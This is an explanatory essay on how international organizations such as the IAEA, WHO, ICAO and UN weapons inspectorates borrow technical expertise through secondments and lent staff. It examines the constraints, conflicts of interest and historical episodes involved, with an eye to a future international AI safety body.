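# How international organizations acquire technical judgement they cannot hire

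## Why international organizations cannot hire the experts they need

Governments set up international organizations by treaty or joint decision to handle matters that cross borders. Each organization has a secretariat, the permanent paid staff who run it. Much of their work is administration and diplomacy, but some organizations must also settle technical questions that few people can answer, and most of those people work for governments, universities or companies. The organizations therefore borrow expertise instead of employing it, as they have for decades in nuclear inspection, climate science, health and aviation. An international body for AI safety would face the same problem more severely, because a few companies have most of the expertise and all of the strongest AI models.

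### Four organizations and what they have to judge

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. It does this through inspections, cameras, seals and sample analyses, together called safeguards. In 2022, safeguards covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 188 countries, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office. The agency's whole secretariat has about 2,560 employees, according to *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Secretariat* (2021), a factsheet from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

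IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces inside a plant to collect dust, and analysts measure the uranium in single particles. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the fissile isotope uranium-235, and most reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 percent. If a particle is enriched far above the level a state has declared, someone has to judge whether it is a trace of hidden enrichment or arrived on second-hand equipment. Such judgements can matter a great deal. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2005) recounts that samples in North Korea in the early 1990s led the IAEA to determine that the country might have continued separating plutonium much later, and in much larger quantities, than it had declared.

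The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, does no research of its own. It assesses the published science for governments and must judge how confident to be in each finding, for example that warming has already made droughts worse in a given region. The World Health Organization (WHO) has to advise countries on whether to use a new vaccine, and for whom, often when much of the trial data comes from the manufacturer. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes the standards for international flight and audits whether each state's aviation authority can oversee its airlines, aircraft and crews in practice. Other states may restrict a country's airlines if it does badly in an audit.

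### Pay

None of the four can simply outbid other employers. Their professional staff fall under the UN common system, which applies one salary scale across organizations and gives the General Assembly final authority over it. *Impact on the post adjustment classification of duty stations*, a circular to personnel directors (Pagan, 2026), traces the scale in force since 1 January 2026 to a General Assembly resolution.

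The salary scale follows the Noblemaire principle, named after Georges Noblemaire, who chaired a League of Nations committee that considered pay in the early 1920s. It holds that international salaries must be high enough to attract citizens of the country with the best-paid national civil service. In practice, the comparison is with the US federal civil service. This works tolerably well in fields where the best people work in ministries and state laboratories, but it is the wrong comparison where they work for private firms.

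In April 2026 the IAEA advertised for a specialist to analyse uranium particles in environmental samples, the task described above. It asked for at least five years' experience with one type of mass spectrometer, which measures isotopes in microscopic particles. It offered a tax-free base salary of $71,335 a year plus a post adjustment (a supplement for the cost of living in the duty city) of $40,162, or about $111,500 in total. The base salary is the bottom step of grade P-3 on the International Civil Service Commission's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*, and the top step of that grade is $92,127. A senior inspector, two grades higher, starts at about $157,000 including post adjustment, according to the IAEA's *Senior Inspector(P5)* notice.

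Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, offers a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, plus equity, in its vacancy notice *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. The job is to run experiments on how to keep powerful AI systems safe, which is roughly the work an international AI safety body would need people for. Salary seems to be the smaller part of what such staff receive. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, cited the company's prospectus for an average compensation cost of $106,920 per employee per month, nearly what the uranium specialist earns in a year. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over*, expected the company's first public sale of shares to make the average employee worth more than $40 million.

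The comparison is somewhat unfair to the IAEA. Anthropic's staff pay income tax on their salaries, and the UN package includes extras such as the rental subsidy described in IAEA's *Conditions of employment for professional staff*, which can cover up to 40 percent of a newcomer's rent. Nuclear analysts also do not usually choose between the IAEA and an AI company. But GAO found in 2005 that the IAEA could not offer competitive salaries for some analysts' posts, and government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, now have the same problem. Shareholdings are a further difficulty that higher salaries would not solve, because a researcher who leaves an AI company for an international body may well still own part of the company they are supposed to judge.

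### Nationality

The IAEA's statute makes efficiency, technical competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring. Subject to that, it requires due regard to members' financial contributions and to recruiting on as wide a geographical basis as possible. The UN Charter also ranks competence above geographical breadth. Neither document therefore requires a manager to prefer a weaker candidate.

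The IAEA's General Conference, in which every member state has a seat, has asked the Director General to intensify efforts to recruit from developing countries and from states with few or no nationals on the staff, including for posts that need specific skills. The agency's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports that nationals of 108 of the 180 member states held regular professional posts as of June 2025. Measured against shares of the budget, the Far East was short by 52 people and North America by 31. For most posts, a wide search probably does no harm and may well help, since an inspectorate with staff from only a few powers would find it hard to persuade other states. The duty to search widely conflicts with the need for particular expertise only when few countries have the required skills.

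### Flat budgets

Since the mid-1980s the IAEA has worked under a policy of zero real growth, under which its regular budget, the part that all members must pay, generally rises only with prices. Exceptions include a real increase of 10 percent that the agency approved in 2003 and spread over several years. In some years the budget has not kept up with prices. Agency officials told GAO that its purchasing power fell 11 percent between July 2021 and October 2022. The agency estimated that it needed a price adjustment of 9.9 percent for 2023 to keep up with prices, but the General Conference approved 4.9 percent.

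Donors fill part of the gap with extrabudgetary funding, which is voluntary money on top of the regular budget. In 2022, the safeguards programme received $27.4 million of it in cash, in addition to $160.6 million from the regular budget. The agency does not allow this money to be spent on inspections or inspectors' salaries, because a donor can withdraw it at any time. This restriction is sensible, but it means that the flat regular budget caps the number of inspectors, while donors can pay for more equipment, training, computer systems, and temporary specialists other than inspectors. A review by the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, JIU (2012), largely accepted the flat budget and advised the Director General to seek more voluntary money.

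### Limits on length of service

The IAEA has a rotation policy for professional posts. A first contract normally lasts three years, and total service normally lasts no more than seven. *Professional staff*, an IAEA recruitment page, gives two main reasons: member states get their nationals back with new expertise, and the agency gets a steady supply of fresh knowledge.

Filling a vacancy takes six to nine months on average after applications close. IAEA officials told GAO in 2005 that inspectors, technicians and engineers then usually need one to two years to become fully capable in the job. That leaves five or six years of full work from each recruit before the agency must search for the same rare skills again. *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards*, an article in the US policy journal Issues in Science and Technology, also lists personnel rules that limit access to the best-qualified inspectors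 among the causes of the agency's "crisis".

Some IAEA staff stay much longer than normal. GAO found one man who had worked there for 25 years and had headed a section in each of the agency's three inspection divisions before he had to leave at the retirement age of 62. The JIU review called for more transparency in how the agency grants these long appointments.

Rotation may also weaken the independence of staff. IAEA staff are international civil servants and may not take instructions from any government, but a person who expects to return to a ministry or a national laboratory in year seven has a reason to stay on good terms with it. It is hard to know how often this affects anyone's judgement, but the incentive is built into the policy, because one of its stated purposes is to return nationals to their home countries.

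### Secret knowledge

Recognizing a hidden enrichment plant requires knowing how enrichment plants work, and states guard that knowledge because it can also be used to make bomb material. They guard weapon design even more closely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes from helping others acquire nuclear weapons, so the IAEA could not share this knowledge freely among an international staff even if it hired people who had it.

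In 2005, IAEA officials told the US Government Accountability Office that only a limited number of countries had candidates with six years in the nuclear field and knowledge of enrichment or of reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. The agency had begun to focus its recruitment on nuclear facilities in five countries. Hiring a satellite image analyst could require approval from the candidate's own government. This account is two decades old, but governments still have the same reason to keep such knowledge secret. In AI, companies keep most of the secrets. They treat the methods for training frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) as commercial property, and employees who leave cannot lawfully take those methods with them.

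### From the crisis of 2005 to the vacancies of 2025

The IAEA faced these obstacles all at once in the early 2000s, in what GAO called a "looming human capital crisis". Of 75 senior inspectors and top safeguards managers, 38 were due to retire within five years. Several of the inspectors about to leave specialized in uranium enrichment, a skill in growing demand. In 2004 the agency considered fewer than 10 percent of applicants for inspector posts well qualified. In most countries fewer students were studying nuclear engineering, and private industry competed for those who graduated. One post for a senior technician to analyze environmental samples stayed empty for more than two years.

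A shortage of qualified candidates seems to be less of a problem today. GAO's 2024 review did not list it among the five groups of factors that could affect safeguards, which were limited resources, the growth of nuclear power, new types of facilities, difficult environments, and political and economic conditions in particular countries. The IAEA's 2025 staffing figures show that professional vacancies drew an average of 142 applications each. Yet 199 of 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. Over those two years, 249 people left and 175 joined. The agency attributed the rise in vacancies to budgetary constraints, which had delayed recruitment.

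The agency may still have trouble finding experts, not just paying for them. The number of applications is a poor measure of how many applicants could do the work, and an average over all professional posts can hide a laboratory that finds nobody. Retirement is also still a problem, since 30 of the 78 professionals who reach retirement age between 2025 and 2027 work in safeguards. But safeguards kept functioning through the retirement wave that worried GAO, probably in part because the agency was already getting much of its specialist work from people it did not employ.

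### Borrowing judgement, and from whom

An organization can borrow people, as when a government lends a specialist to work inside the secretariat. Under one such arrangement, donors paid for 35 "cost-free experts" in IAEA safeguards in 2022. An organization can also convene a panel of outside scientists or officials who advise it or write its findings themselves. Or it can send work to its member states' laboratories, as the IAEA does with many of its samples. The IAEA partly acknowledges this reliance on outsiders when it says that its professional staff both contribute as experts and organize the contributions of other experts.

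Those who lend expertise may want something in return. A government may want a rival found guilty or an ally cleared, while a company may want a lenient standard or a favourable verdict on its product. An arrangement can therefore secure independence from governments but not from industry, or the reverse. A specialist employed by a government may have no ties to any company but still depend on that government for a career. A panel of company engineers may be beyond the control of any government but share their employers' outlook. If the organization adopts that outlook, the result is capture, in which it comes to serve the industry it should be judging.

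The IAEA depends mainly on governments, especially the United States. According to GAO, in 2022 the United States supplied about 36 percent of the agency's budget, including voluntary cash contributions, and took on 105 of the 410 tasks for which the safeguards programme had asked members for help. Sometimes the agency depends on industry and a government through the same organization. Since 2021 it has signed partnership agreements with seven "non-traditional" bodies, including the technical academy of Rosatom, which runs Russia's nuclear industry and is part of the Russian state.

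Five questions bring out where an arrangement is exposed:

1. Who chooses the expert? A lender who picks the person can pick the opinion.
2. Who pays? This covers the salary during the work and also the job the expert goes back to.
3. Who sets the question? An honest answer to a narrow question can still mislead.
4. Who can check the answer? Somebody needs both the skill and the access to repeat the work.
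5. Who signs the conclusion? The signatory takes the blame for an error, and can also refuse to sign.

In 2003 the IAEA asked the United States for a specialist in environmental samples whose skills were unique, according to a 2005 GAO report. The agency would not hire him because he was 62 and its retirement rule allowed almost no exceptions, so the United States engaged him as a part-time consultant to the IAEA, at a higher cost. The United States found and paid him, but the IAEA set the question and would still issue any conclusion about a state under its own name. No company was involved, so the arrangement created no conflict of interest with industry. Its weakness was that an agency that borrows someone for a skill nobody else has will find it hard to check what he tells it.

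## Staff lent by governments

In a secondment, an employer, usually a government, lends a person to an organization for a fixed time. At the IAEA, most seconded staff are cost-free experts, whose costs a member state pays. Most of these experts come through a support programme, a member state's standing scheme for providing the agency with experts, equipment, training and laboratory work.

The United States set up the first support programme in 1977. According to GAO, member states thought the IAEA should carry out inspections and leave research to them, so they took on developing new equipment and techniques. The agency now has 24 support programmes, 23 belonging to countries and one to the European Commission, according to its *Member States Support Programmes*. In 2022, voluntary contributions paid for 24 junior professional officers as well as the 35 cost-free experts. No later total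 seems to be public.

### From request to contract

One British loan began when the IAEA's safeguards department wanted an experienced analyst of satellite images who also knew the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from uranium ore to used fuel. The department makes such requests on a standard form, the SP-1, which describes the task. The British government funds its support programme, and the United Kingdom National Nuclear Laboratory runs it. The laboratory checks each request against national capabilities and priorities before the programme accepts or declines it.

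The programme accepted this one. The department selected an analyst, who started in January 2020 on a two-year term that the programme later extended to January 2025. The laboratory's report, *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*, describes such loans as a way to get experts for "the limited period required to complete a specialised work programme". But the same British programme had supplied an analyst when the IAEA's imagery unit opened in 2001, and two decades later the agency was still borrowing people for what had become routine work.

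The American procedure gives the lender more formal control. An interagency committee, the Subgroup on Safeguards Technical Support (SSTS), decides which requests to accept. The Department of Energy chairs it, and the State Department, the Defense Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission each have a vote. The SSTS's *U.S. Support to IAEA Safeguards* (2017) requires every accepted task to be consistent with US government goals.

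After the committee approves a request, an office at Brookhaven National Laboratory looks for at least three candidates by advertising the position and asking national laboratories and private companies for nominations. Under SSTS's *Cost-Free Experts and Junior Professional Officers* (2017), candidates must be younger than 65 and normally must be US citizens. The office screens the applicants and sends those it approves to the IAEA, which interviews them, picks one and makes an offer.

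The agency therefore makes the final choice, but only among people the lender has already approved. It can reject a weak candidate, but to look for a better one in another country it must start again with another programme. Private companies may also nominate people, so staff lent by a government can come from industry.

According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Cost-Free Experts*, the IAEA was preparing an offer to an AI engineer under this procedure in autumn 2026. The IAEA's *Job Description* calls for someone who can adapt openly available language models to safeguards work and run them on the agency's own secure computers. It requires at least five years' experience with AI-enhanced systems and marks the post as not subject to "GD", which presumably means geographical distribution.

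The engineer's post is graded P-3, the same as the uranium-particle specialist's. In the usual American arrangement, the expert gets a fixed-term IAEA contract and the United States reimburses the agency for the full cost. This lets the agency hire beyond its flat regular budget, but it probably still has to follow its pay scale, which is the bigger obstacle to hiring in AI. Less commonly, the lender pays the expert directly, which might allow a higher salary but keeps the expert on the lender's payroll.

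### The work in Vienna and the return home

Cost-free experts are employees of the IAEA, with much the same rights and duties as other staff. Under the American rules, they may take part in inspections but may not act as inspectors, manage staff or sign documents for the agency. A lent expert can therefore influence a conclusion but cannot issue it.

Each expert follows a work plan agreed with a supervisor and writes quarterly progress reports. The supervisor passes these to the IAEA office that coordinates the support programmes, and the safeguards department submits them to Brookhaven. A government that lends staff can fairly expect to know whether it is getting what it pays for. The reports presumably leave out confidential findings about states, but they regularly show one government how the agency is developing its methods.

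American loans start at two years and can run to five. GAO gives a range of one to seven years across all programmes. The US committee prefers to lend people for new subjects or one-time needs, and considers the IAEA responsible for staffing its essential, routine and long-term work. But the committee's rules also list helping the agency to "cope with budget constraints" as a purpose of a loan. Britain has lent a communications officer to draft public information and prepare talking points. Those skills are hardly rare, so the loan looks more like a way to fill a post the agency could not fund.

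Junior professional officers are cheaper and less specialized. The American programme takes people aged 18 to 32 for two years. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Junior Professional Officers*, they can maintain databases, test equipment and collect published information that may reveal undeclared nuclear activities. This means that a person from one country, early in their career, can help gather the material the agency uses to judge another country. A senior staff member supervises the work.

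The lending state expects to benefit when its staff come home. The IAEA advertises the "development of a Member State's competencies" as a reason to place experts with it. Gallucci and Poe (2015), in *Safeguards Workforce Repatriation, Retention and Utilization*, examined how well this had worked for the United States. They interviewed 11 former IAEA workers by telephone, and 20 of the 35 people they invited then answered an online survey. Both groups included cost-free experts, junior officers and regular IAEA employees.

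Of the 20, 90 percent said they had returned with valuable skills, but a slight majority felt that their current employer did not recognize or use them well. More than half spent less than one day a week on safeguards, and a quarter spent none. The sample is small, and people with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. Respondents mainly blamed a lack of money. National laboratories had hired many of them, but several then had to win funding project by project, in a field where the government is the main customer. Experts in Vienna therefore have a further reason to stay on good terms with their home government, though the survey did not ask whether anyone had felt such pressure.

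### Voluntary money and the inspectors' salaries

The IAEA's safeguards department wrote in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (January 2026) that improvements to its capabilities were "evermore dependent" on voluntary money and support in kind, and that sustained and predictable outside support was "not optional". Its top priorities for this support include replacing critical laboratory instruments, building data systems and making sure the department could keep working after a major cyberattack, all of which an inspectorate needs to do its ordinary job.

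The department is also exploring a fund, or some similar mechanism, through which private companies and others could give money, services or equipment for innovation projects. It suggests that companies might contribute as part of their corporate social responsibility programmes. The agency has depended mostly on governments until now, so this would expose it to new conflicts of interest. A software company with no nuclear business might be a harmless donor, but the fund would need a rule to distinguish it from a reactor builder whose designs need a safeguards approach or an operator whose plants the agency inspects.

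The ban on using voluntary money for inspections and inspectors' salaries remains in force. The agency justifies it by the need for reliable funding rather than inspectors' independence, but the ban protects both. If donors could pay inspectors, a state could fund closer scrutiny of a rival, or threaten to withdraw its money when inspectors turned to an ally. When the regular budget pays for inspections, the inspected states contribute too, and no donor can attach a condition to a particular inspector's job.

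An organization can quickly lose posts paid from voluntary funds if donors change their minds. In 2024 the IAEA's voluntary cash income fell by €31.9 million, or 11.4 percent, according to the agency. Its spending on salaries and benefits rose by 14.6 percent that year, mainly because it had more staff in such posts and because pay and benefits increased. The agency also limits staff costs to 75 percent of its regular budget, according to *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide from the Vienna research centre VCDNP. This limit gives managers another reason to seek outside money when they need people.

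The rule is hardest to follow when the agency's duties suddenly grow, as they did under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The IAEA estimated that monitoring the agreement would cost about $10 million a year for 15 years, on top of the existing safeguards budget. According to GAO's *Iran Nuclear Agreement* (2016), voluntary contributions were to cover all of this through 2016. The agency then planned to request about $5.7 million a year from the regular budget, including the inspector costs. So it seems to have let voluntary money pay for some inspection work, though it treated this as temporary.

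Money did not produce experienced inspectors either. The agency planned to move 18 of them to Iran from other divisions, and to cover possible gaps elsewhere with remote monitoring and cost-free experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) warned that chronic shortages would degrade the quality of safeguards judgements, and reported that some member-state officials had the impression, unsupported by measurement, that this might already be happening. The episode shows how lent staff can support inspections without doing them, by freeing regular staff for work that only regular staff may do.

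### The United Nations dispute over gratis personnel

The United Nations had a much angrier argument about lent staff in the 1990s. It called them gratis personnel because governments provided them free of charge. Peacekeeping had expanded, the organization was short of money, and the General Assembly itself had encouraged the Secretary-General to ask member states for officers. On 31 October 1996 the secretariat had 442 people on loan, not counting long-accepted categories such as interns and technical cooperation experts.

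The largest group, 141 people, worked in the Department of Peacekeeping Operations. Another 112 served with the weapons inspectors in Iraq, 87 with the war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, and 64 in humanitarian affairs. Most of the peacekeeping group were military officers. Pakistan's delegate said that 125 of the department's 143 military personnel were on loan, and that the department had in effect been "subcontracted to a handful of Member States".

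Thirty-four countries had lent people to the department, but the burden and the influence were uneven. Tanzania, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, said that members of the group filled 32 of 125 positions, which leaves 93 for 21 other countries. At the tribunals, the group had one person out of 63. South Korea's delegate put the developed countries' share of all gratis personnel at 80 percent. The debate, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997) and *Summary Record of the 51st Meeting* (1997), gives few figures for individual countries. The United States said that it provided "significant numbers", and Turkey said that it had four officers in the department.

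Tanzania attributed the imbalance to the requirement that a country pay its officer's salary and living costs in New York. Poor countries could not afford to take part, even though they had sent thousands of soldiers to the missions the department ran. Tanzania also pointed out that some of the countries pressing hardest for a smaller UN budget saw little wrong with gratis personnel. A government could thus vote to cut the permanent staff and then lend its own people to do the work.

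The other main objection was about authority. Gratis personnel mostly remained employees of their own governments. They were not subject to Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids staff to take instructions from any government, and the Secretary-General could not hold them fully to account. Yet some ran units of the secretariat or spoke for the Secretary-General in talks with member states. Cuba's delegate went furthest, alleging that certain states used the loans to infiltrate the secretariat, influence its decisions and obtain sensitive information.

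Tanzania, Pakistan and Cuba cited no decision that a lent officer had skewed. Their best evidence was indirect. When the secretariat asked some governments to propose candidates for vacant UN posts, those governments replied that they would rather lend people. Lent staff stay on their government's payroll, and Cuba took the replies as proof that those governments wanted control. A less sinister explanation is that armies want their officers to come back rather than leave for a UN career.

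Several rich countries shared some of these worries. Japan's delegate was concerned that people nominated by governments occasionally made decisions in the secretariat, and asked why the UN could not fill a budgeted post with a regular employee.

The Netherlands, speaking for the European Union and nine associated countries, defended the loans case by case, arguing that nearly all of them arose from special circumstances and from requests by the General Assembly. It said that the tribunals had been slow to recruit, and that their prosecutors could not have achieved what they had without lent investigators and lawyers. The Union accepted that the UN needed a uniform policy, but considered the limits proposed by the Secretary-General "unnecessarily restrictive". It also opposed a cap on the share of lent staff in any one unit.

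The United States added that only serving officers had some of the expertise that peacekeeping needed, and that regular recruitment would have filled the posts too late. It conceded that some international civil servants were reporting to lent personnel, and that UN staff rules did not bind those personnel. It wanted to correct both problems and keep the practice of lending staff.

Turkey's delegate objected to the suggestion of divided loyalty. He said that more than a million soldiers had served in UN peacekeeping while on their governments' payrolls, and asked why a few officers in New York would be less trustworthy. The analogy is weak, because a soldier on patrol does not help to decide which countries' troops, suppliers or plans the UN will use. As evidence of good supervision, he also mentioned that the UN sent Turkey annual performance reports on its officers. But this rather helps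 the critics, because an officer's superiors at home could see how the UN had judged them and consider it when deciding on promotions.

The loans also cost the UN some money. Pakistan's delegate, citing the Secretary-General's figures, put the recurring cost of administrative support for lent military officers at $2.21 million a year. The UN sometimes charged lenders an extra 13 percent to cover such costs, which the United States and Turkey opposed.

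On 15 September 1997 the General Assembly adopted resolution 51/243 without a vote. As summarized in the UN General Assembly's *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997), it told the Secretary-General not to seek gratis personnel for financial reasons or use them as a substitute for regular staff. It left two exceptions:

- After the Assembly has approved a budget, the UN may borrow expertise that it does not have, for very specialized functions and a limited time.
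- When the UN takes on a new or larger mandate, it may borrow people for urgent, temporary help until the Assembly decides on the resources.

The resolution also gave gratis personnel the same obligations as staff members, including the ban on taking instructions from governments. The UN had to tell all member states about any need for lent staff and choose people openly, from as wide an area as possible. The developing countries had therefore won most of what they wanted, while lent staff were still allowed in the cases the European Union had defended most convincingly. Parts of the IAEA's practice would probably not meet these requirements, since the American programme recruits only Americans and openly offers help with tight budgets.

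By 1 November 1997 the number of gratis personnel had fallen to 204, of whom 130 worked in peacekeeping. Comparing this with the earlier count of 442 overstates the reduction, because the later count does not list the Iraq weapons inspectors and excludes 80 members of a disaster assessment team whom the UN called on when needed. The UN also decided to move lent humanitarian staff into one of the accepted categories.

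The Secretary-General planned to end by 31 December 1999 the remaining loans that fell outside the exceptions. In the United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997), he expected no harm in several small offices but warned that an immediate large-scale withdrawal "would seriously jeopardize" the peacekeeping department's work. He intended to ask for new budgeted posts, though he could not yet say how many. All but 22 of the 204 existing agreements were due to expire by the end of 1998.

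The department was badly short of staff soon afterwards. In 2000 a panel under the Algerian diplomat Lakhdar Brahimi, in its *Report of the Panel on United Nations Peace Operations*, counted 32 officers at headquarters who provided military planning and guidance for 27,000 troops. It is hard to say how much of this shortage the phase-out caused, because the UN had also taken on large new missions in Kosovo, East Timor and Sierra Leone in 1999, which would have strained the department even with the lent officers. But it seems clear that member states removed those officers faster than they paid for replacements. The panel recommended a substantial increase in funding for headquarters staff.

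### Where lent officials' loyalties lie

In the 1997 debate, the president of the UN staff committee argued that the loyalties of gratis personnel "would logically lie with those responsible for their remuneration". Political scientists have examined a similar question at the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, which borrows officials from member governments as "seconded national experts". Their home employers keep paying their salaries. If officials are loyal to whoever pays them, these experts should act for their governments.

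*The Compound Machinery of Government* (Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol, 2008) drew on surveys and interviews with current and former national experts at the Commission. It found that their behaviour there reflected a mixture of their department, their professional expertise and the Commission as a whole, and that loyalty to the home government did not dominate. This effect largely disappeared once the experts returned home. The researchers attributed the pattern mostly to officials' current position in an organization, and less to any deep change in their outlook.

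This evidence counts against the crude form of the payroll argument, but it is self-reported, and few officials would tell a researcher that they had served their government when they were supposed to serve the Commission. Much of the Commission's work is also less sensitive than deciding whether a state is hiding a nuclear programme. A lent official who is impartial on most files may still favour their government on the one that matters to it.

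The findings also suggest that the greatest risk is that a lender can choose whom to send, control the job they return to, and hear what they learned once they are back. If people adapt to whichever organization they currently work in, the lender has little to gain from instructing them every day, and a ban on taking instructions does not address the greater risk. Longer terms, open selection and a guaranteed job at home would help more, although a long loan also makes the organization more dependent on the lender.

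### Borrowing from regulators and from companies

ICAO, the aviation organization, also accepts staff from member states at the lender's expense. National aviation authorities are the natural lenders because their staff already license pilots, certify aircraft and supervise airlines, and so bring current practical knowledge. But ICAO may borrow from the same authorities it has to audit, so it matters which files a lent official is allowed to handle.

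The WHO distinguishes more strictly between types of lender. Under its *Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors*, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2016, it does not accept secondments from private companies. Non-governmental organizations, philanthropic foundations and academic institutions may lend staff to provide specific technical expertise, but not to fill managerial or sensitive positions, and for no more than two years. The WHO must report these loans to its member states and justify them.

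The WHO's ban on secondment from companies makes sense in light of the European research. A drug company's employee might work honestly for the WHO for two years, but would then return to an employer with a direct interest in what the WHO recommends. The framework also treats business associations as part of the private sector, so companies cannot lend people through a trade body. It does not cover staff lent by governments, because it applies only to non-state actors. The ban also does not by itself stop the WHO from hiring someone who has resigned from a company but still owns its shares.

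## Inspectors and auditors on loan

A lent specialist at headquarters mostly works on methods and equipment, but one who joins a field team enters a plant or ministry, sees its secrets, and helps write a finding about a named state or plant. The lending government can gain by learning those secrets or influencing the finding. Even if it does neither, the inspected state can cite the inspector's nationality as a reason to reject the result.

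The UN's weapons inspections in Iraq allow an unusually good comparison between borrowed and employed inspectors, because the Security Council set up two bodies in turn for the same task. Governments lent and paid the first body's inspectors, while the UN employed the second's.

### UNSCOM: inspectors on government payrolls

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range over 150 kilometres. The IAEA took responsibility for the nuclear part, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), took the rest and reported directly to the Council. According to an article in Global Policy Forum's archive, UNSCOM began as a panel of 21 experts without permanent staff and had no budget within the UN system.

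Governments gave UNSCOM the money, equipment and staff it lacked. A participant recalled in a United Nations interview that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Britain, Japan and the United States gave money. France sent protective suits and gas masks, Britain computers, the United States laboratory equipment, and Germany helicopter support. Governments also supplied and paid the professional staff, while UN funds covered only the support staff. Money from Iraqi oil sales later helped pay for the work, but UNSCOM still relied mainly on inspectors on loan from governments.

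Inspectors on loan from governments gave the UN Special Commission in Iraq skills that the UN's own staff did not have. Few people outside national weapons programmes had ever made a nerve agent or designed a missile, and governments could quickly send some who had. The inspectors found a good deal that Iraq had hidden. In 1995, after they traced large unexplained imports of growth media for bacteria, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme.

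Lent staff also gave intelligence services easy access to inspections. On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that the United States had spied on Iraq through UNSCOM. An extract published by the Institute for Public Accuracy shows that the story drew on government employees and on documents describing the classified operation. The Independent reported that officers of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had worked under cover in the inspection teams since soon after 1991. It cited unnamed sources in the British government and at the UN.

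These reports appeared after the inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998, but they supported what Iraq had long suspected and made it much harder to argue that UNSCOM should return. A UN employee can spy too, but an intelligence service has to recruit that employee or get its own officer hired through open competition, whereas a government that chooses and pays the inspectors can simply nominate a spy.

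### UNMOVIC: the same task with UN contracts

In 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That December, Security Council resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff would be international civil servants from "the broadest possible geographical base".

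Hans Blix, a Swedish former head of the IAEA, became UNMOVIC's executive chairman. His organizational plan, which the United Nations (2000) published that April, put the regular staff on the UN payroll. For rarer skills, UNMOVIC would keep a roster of outside experts who had completed its training and give them UN contracts when it called them up. It would accept cost-free experts only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. A small share of Iraq's oil exports paid for UNMOVIC, according to its *Basic facts*, but Iraq had no part in choosing the inspectors.

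UNSCOM had depended largely on the skills people brought. UNMOVIC planned technical courses on weapons, related civilian industries, monitoring methods and safety, as well as cultural training on national sensitivities and handling confrontations. StrategyPage (2002) reported in June that the training lasted a month and that UNMOVIC had 58 professional staff and a list of 230 experts available at short notice.

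Under the plan, an inspector's reading of a site passed through several other people before it became a conclusion. Inspectors reported through the head of a Baghdad centre to an operations division in New York. A separate division assessed their findings and led the drafting of a quarterly report, which Blix then sent to the Security Council through the Secretary-General.

Intelligence could flow only from governments to UNMOVIC. Only Blix and one office received it, and the official in charge of that office shared sensitive material only with Blix and the people he named. But the plan let UNMOVIC tell governments what information would particularly interest it, and such a request can reveal what inspectors suspect.

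The new design reduced individual governments' influence over the staff but gave the Security Council as a whole more control. A "College of Commissioners" of 17 weapons experts advised Blix on important policy decisions and on his reports. *Secretary General Names Iraqi Weapons Commission Advisors* (Aita, 2000), a US government news item, called the American member the "U.S. Representative", a title that does not fit an independent adviser. The Washington Institute, a US think tank, complained that the emphasis was now on supervising the chairman rather than controlling Iraq. It thought UNMOVIC could succeed only if the Council's political climate was supportive.

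The UN also lost some experience in the change. By April 2000 about two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those who remained had to compete with outside applicants for the new posts. UNMOVIC then had more than two years to recruit and train people before Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002, whereas UNSCOM had needed its first teams within months of a war. A body that must start at once may have little choice but to borrow staff, which is why the UN's 1997 rules on gratis personnel made an exception for urgent new mandates.

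UNMOVIC had 100 inspectors between November 2002 and March 2003, according to the Carnegie Endowment. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and the much larger American search after the invasion found none either. So the loss of experience does not seem to have led the inspectors to seriously wrong conclusions. UNMOVIC also had no spying scandal like UNSCOM's, but this is only weak evidence that UN contracts keep intelligence services out, because UNMOVIC worked in Iraq for less than four months, compared with more than seven years for UNSCOM.

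### The IAEA's Iraq team and weapon secrets

UN contracts help less when only a few governments have the knowledge. Before the war, the IAEA knew Iraq's nuclear programme only from twice-yearly inspections of one declared research centre, according to Thome (1992), a former member of its Iraq team. Its inspectors were good at accounting for nuclear material, but according to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, they needed a lot of outside help to investigate bomb design and gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Kelley took part in the IAEA's inspections of weapons programmes in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, so he knows the work first-hand but is partly judging his own colleagues.

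In November 2002 the Iraq team had 21 members and was adding 12 more, according to the IAEA. They came from 13 countries, including all five recognized nuclear-weapon states. The team had existed for more than a decade by then, and Kelley credits it with thoroughly documenting that Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme of any kind.

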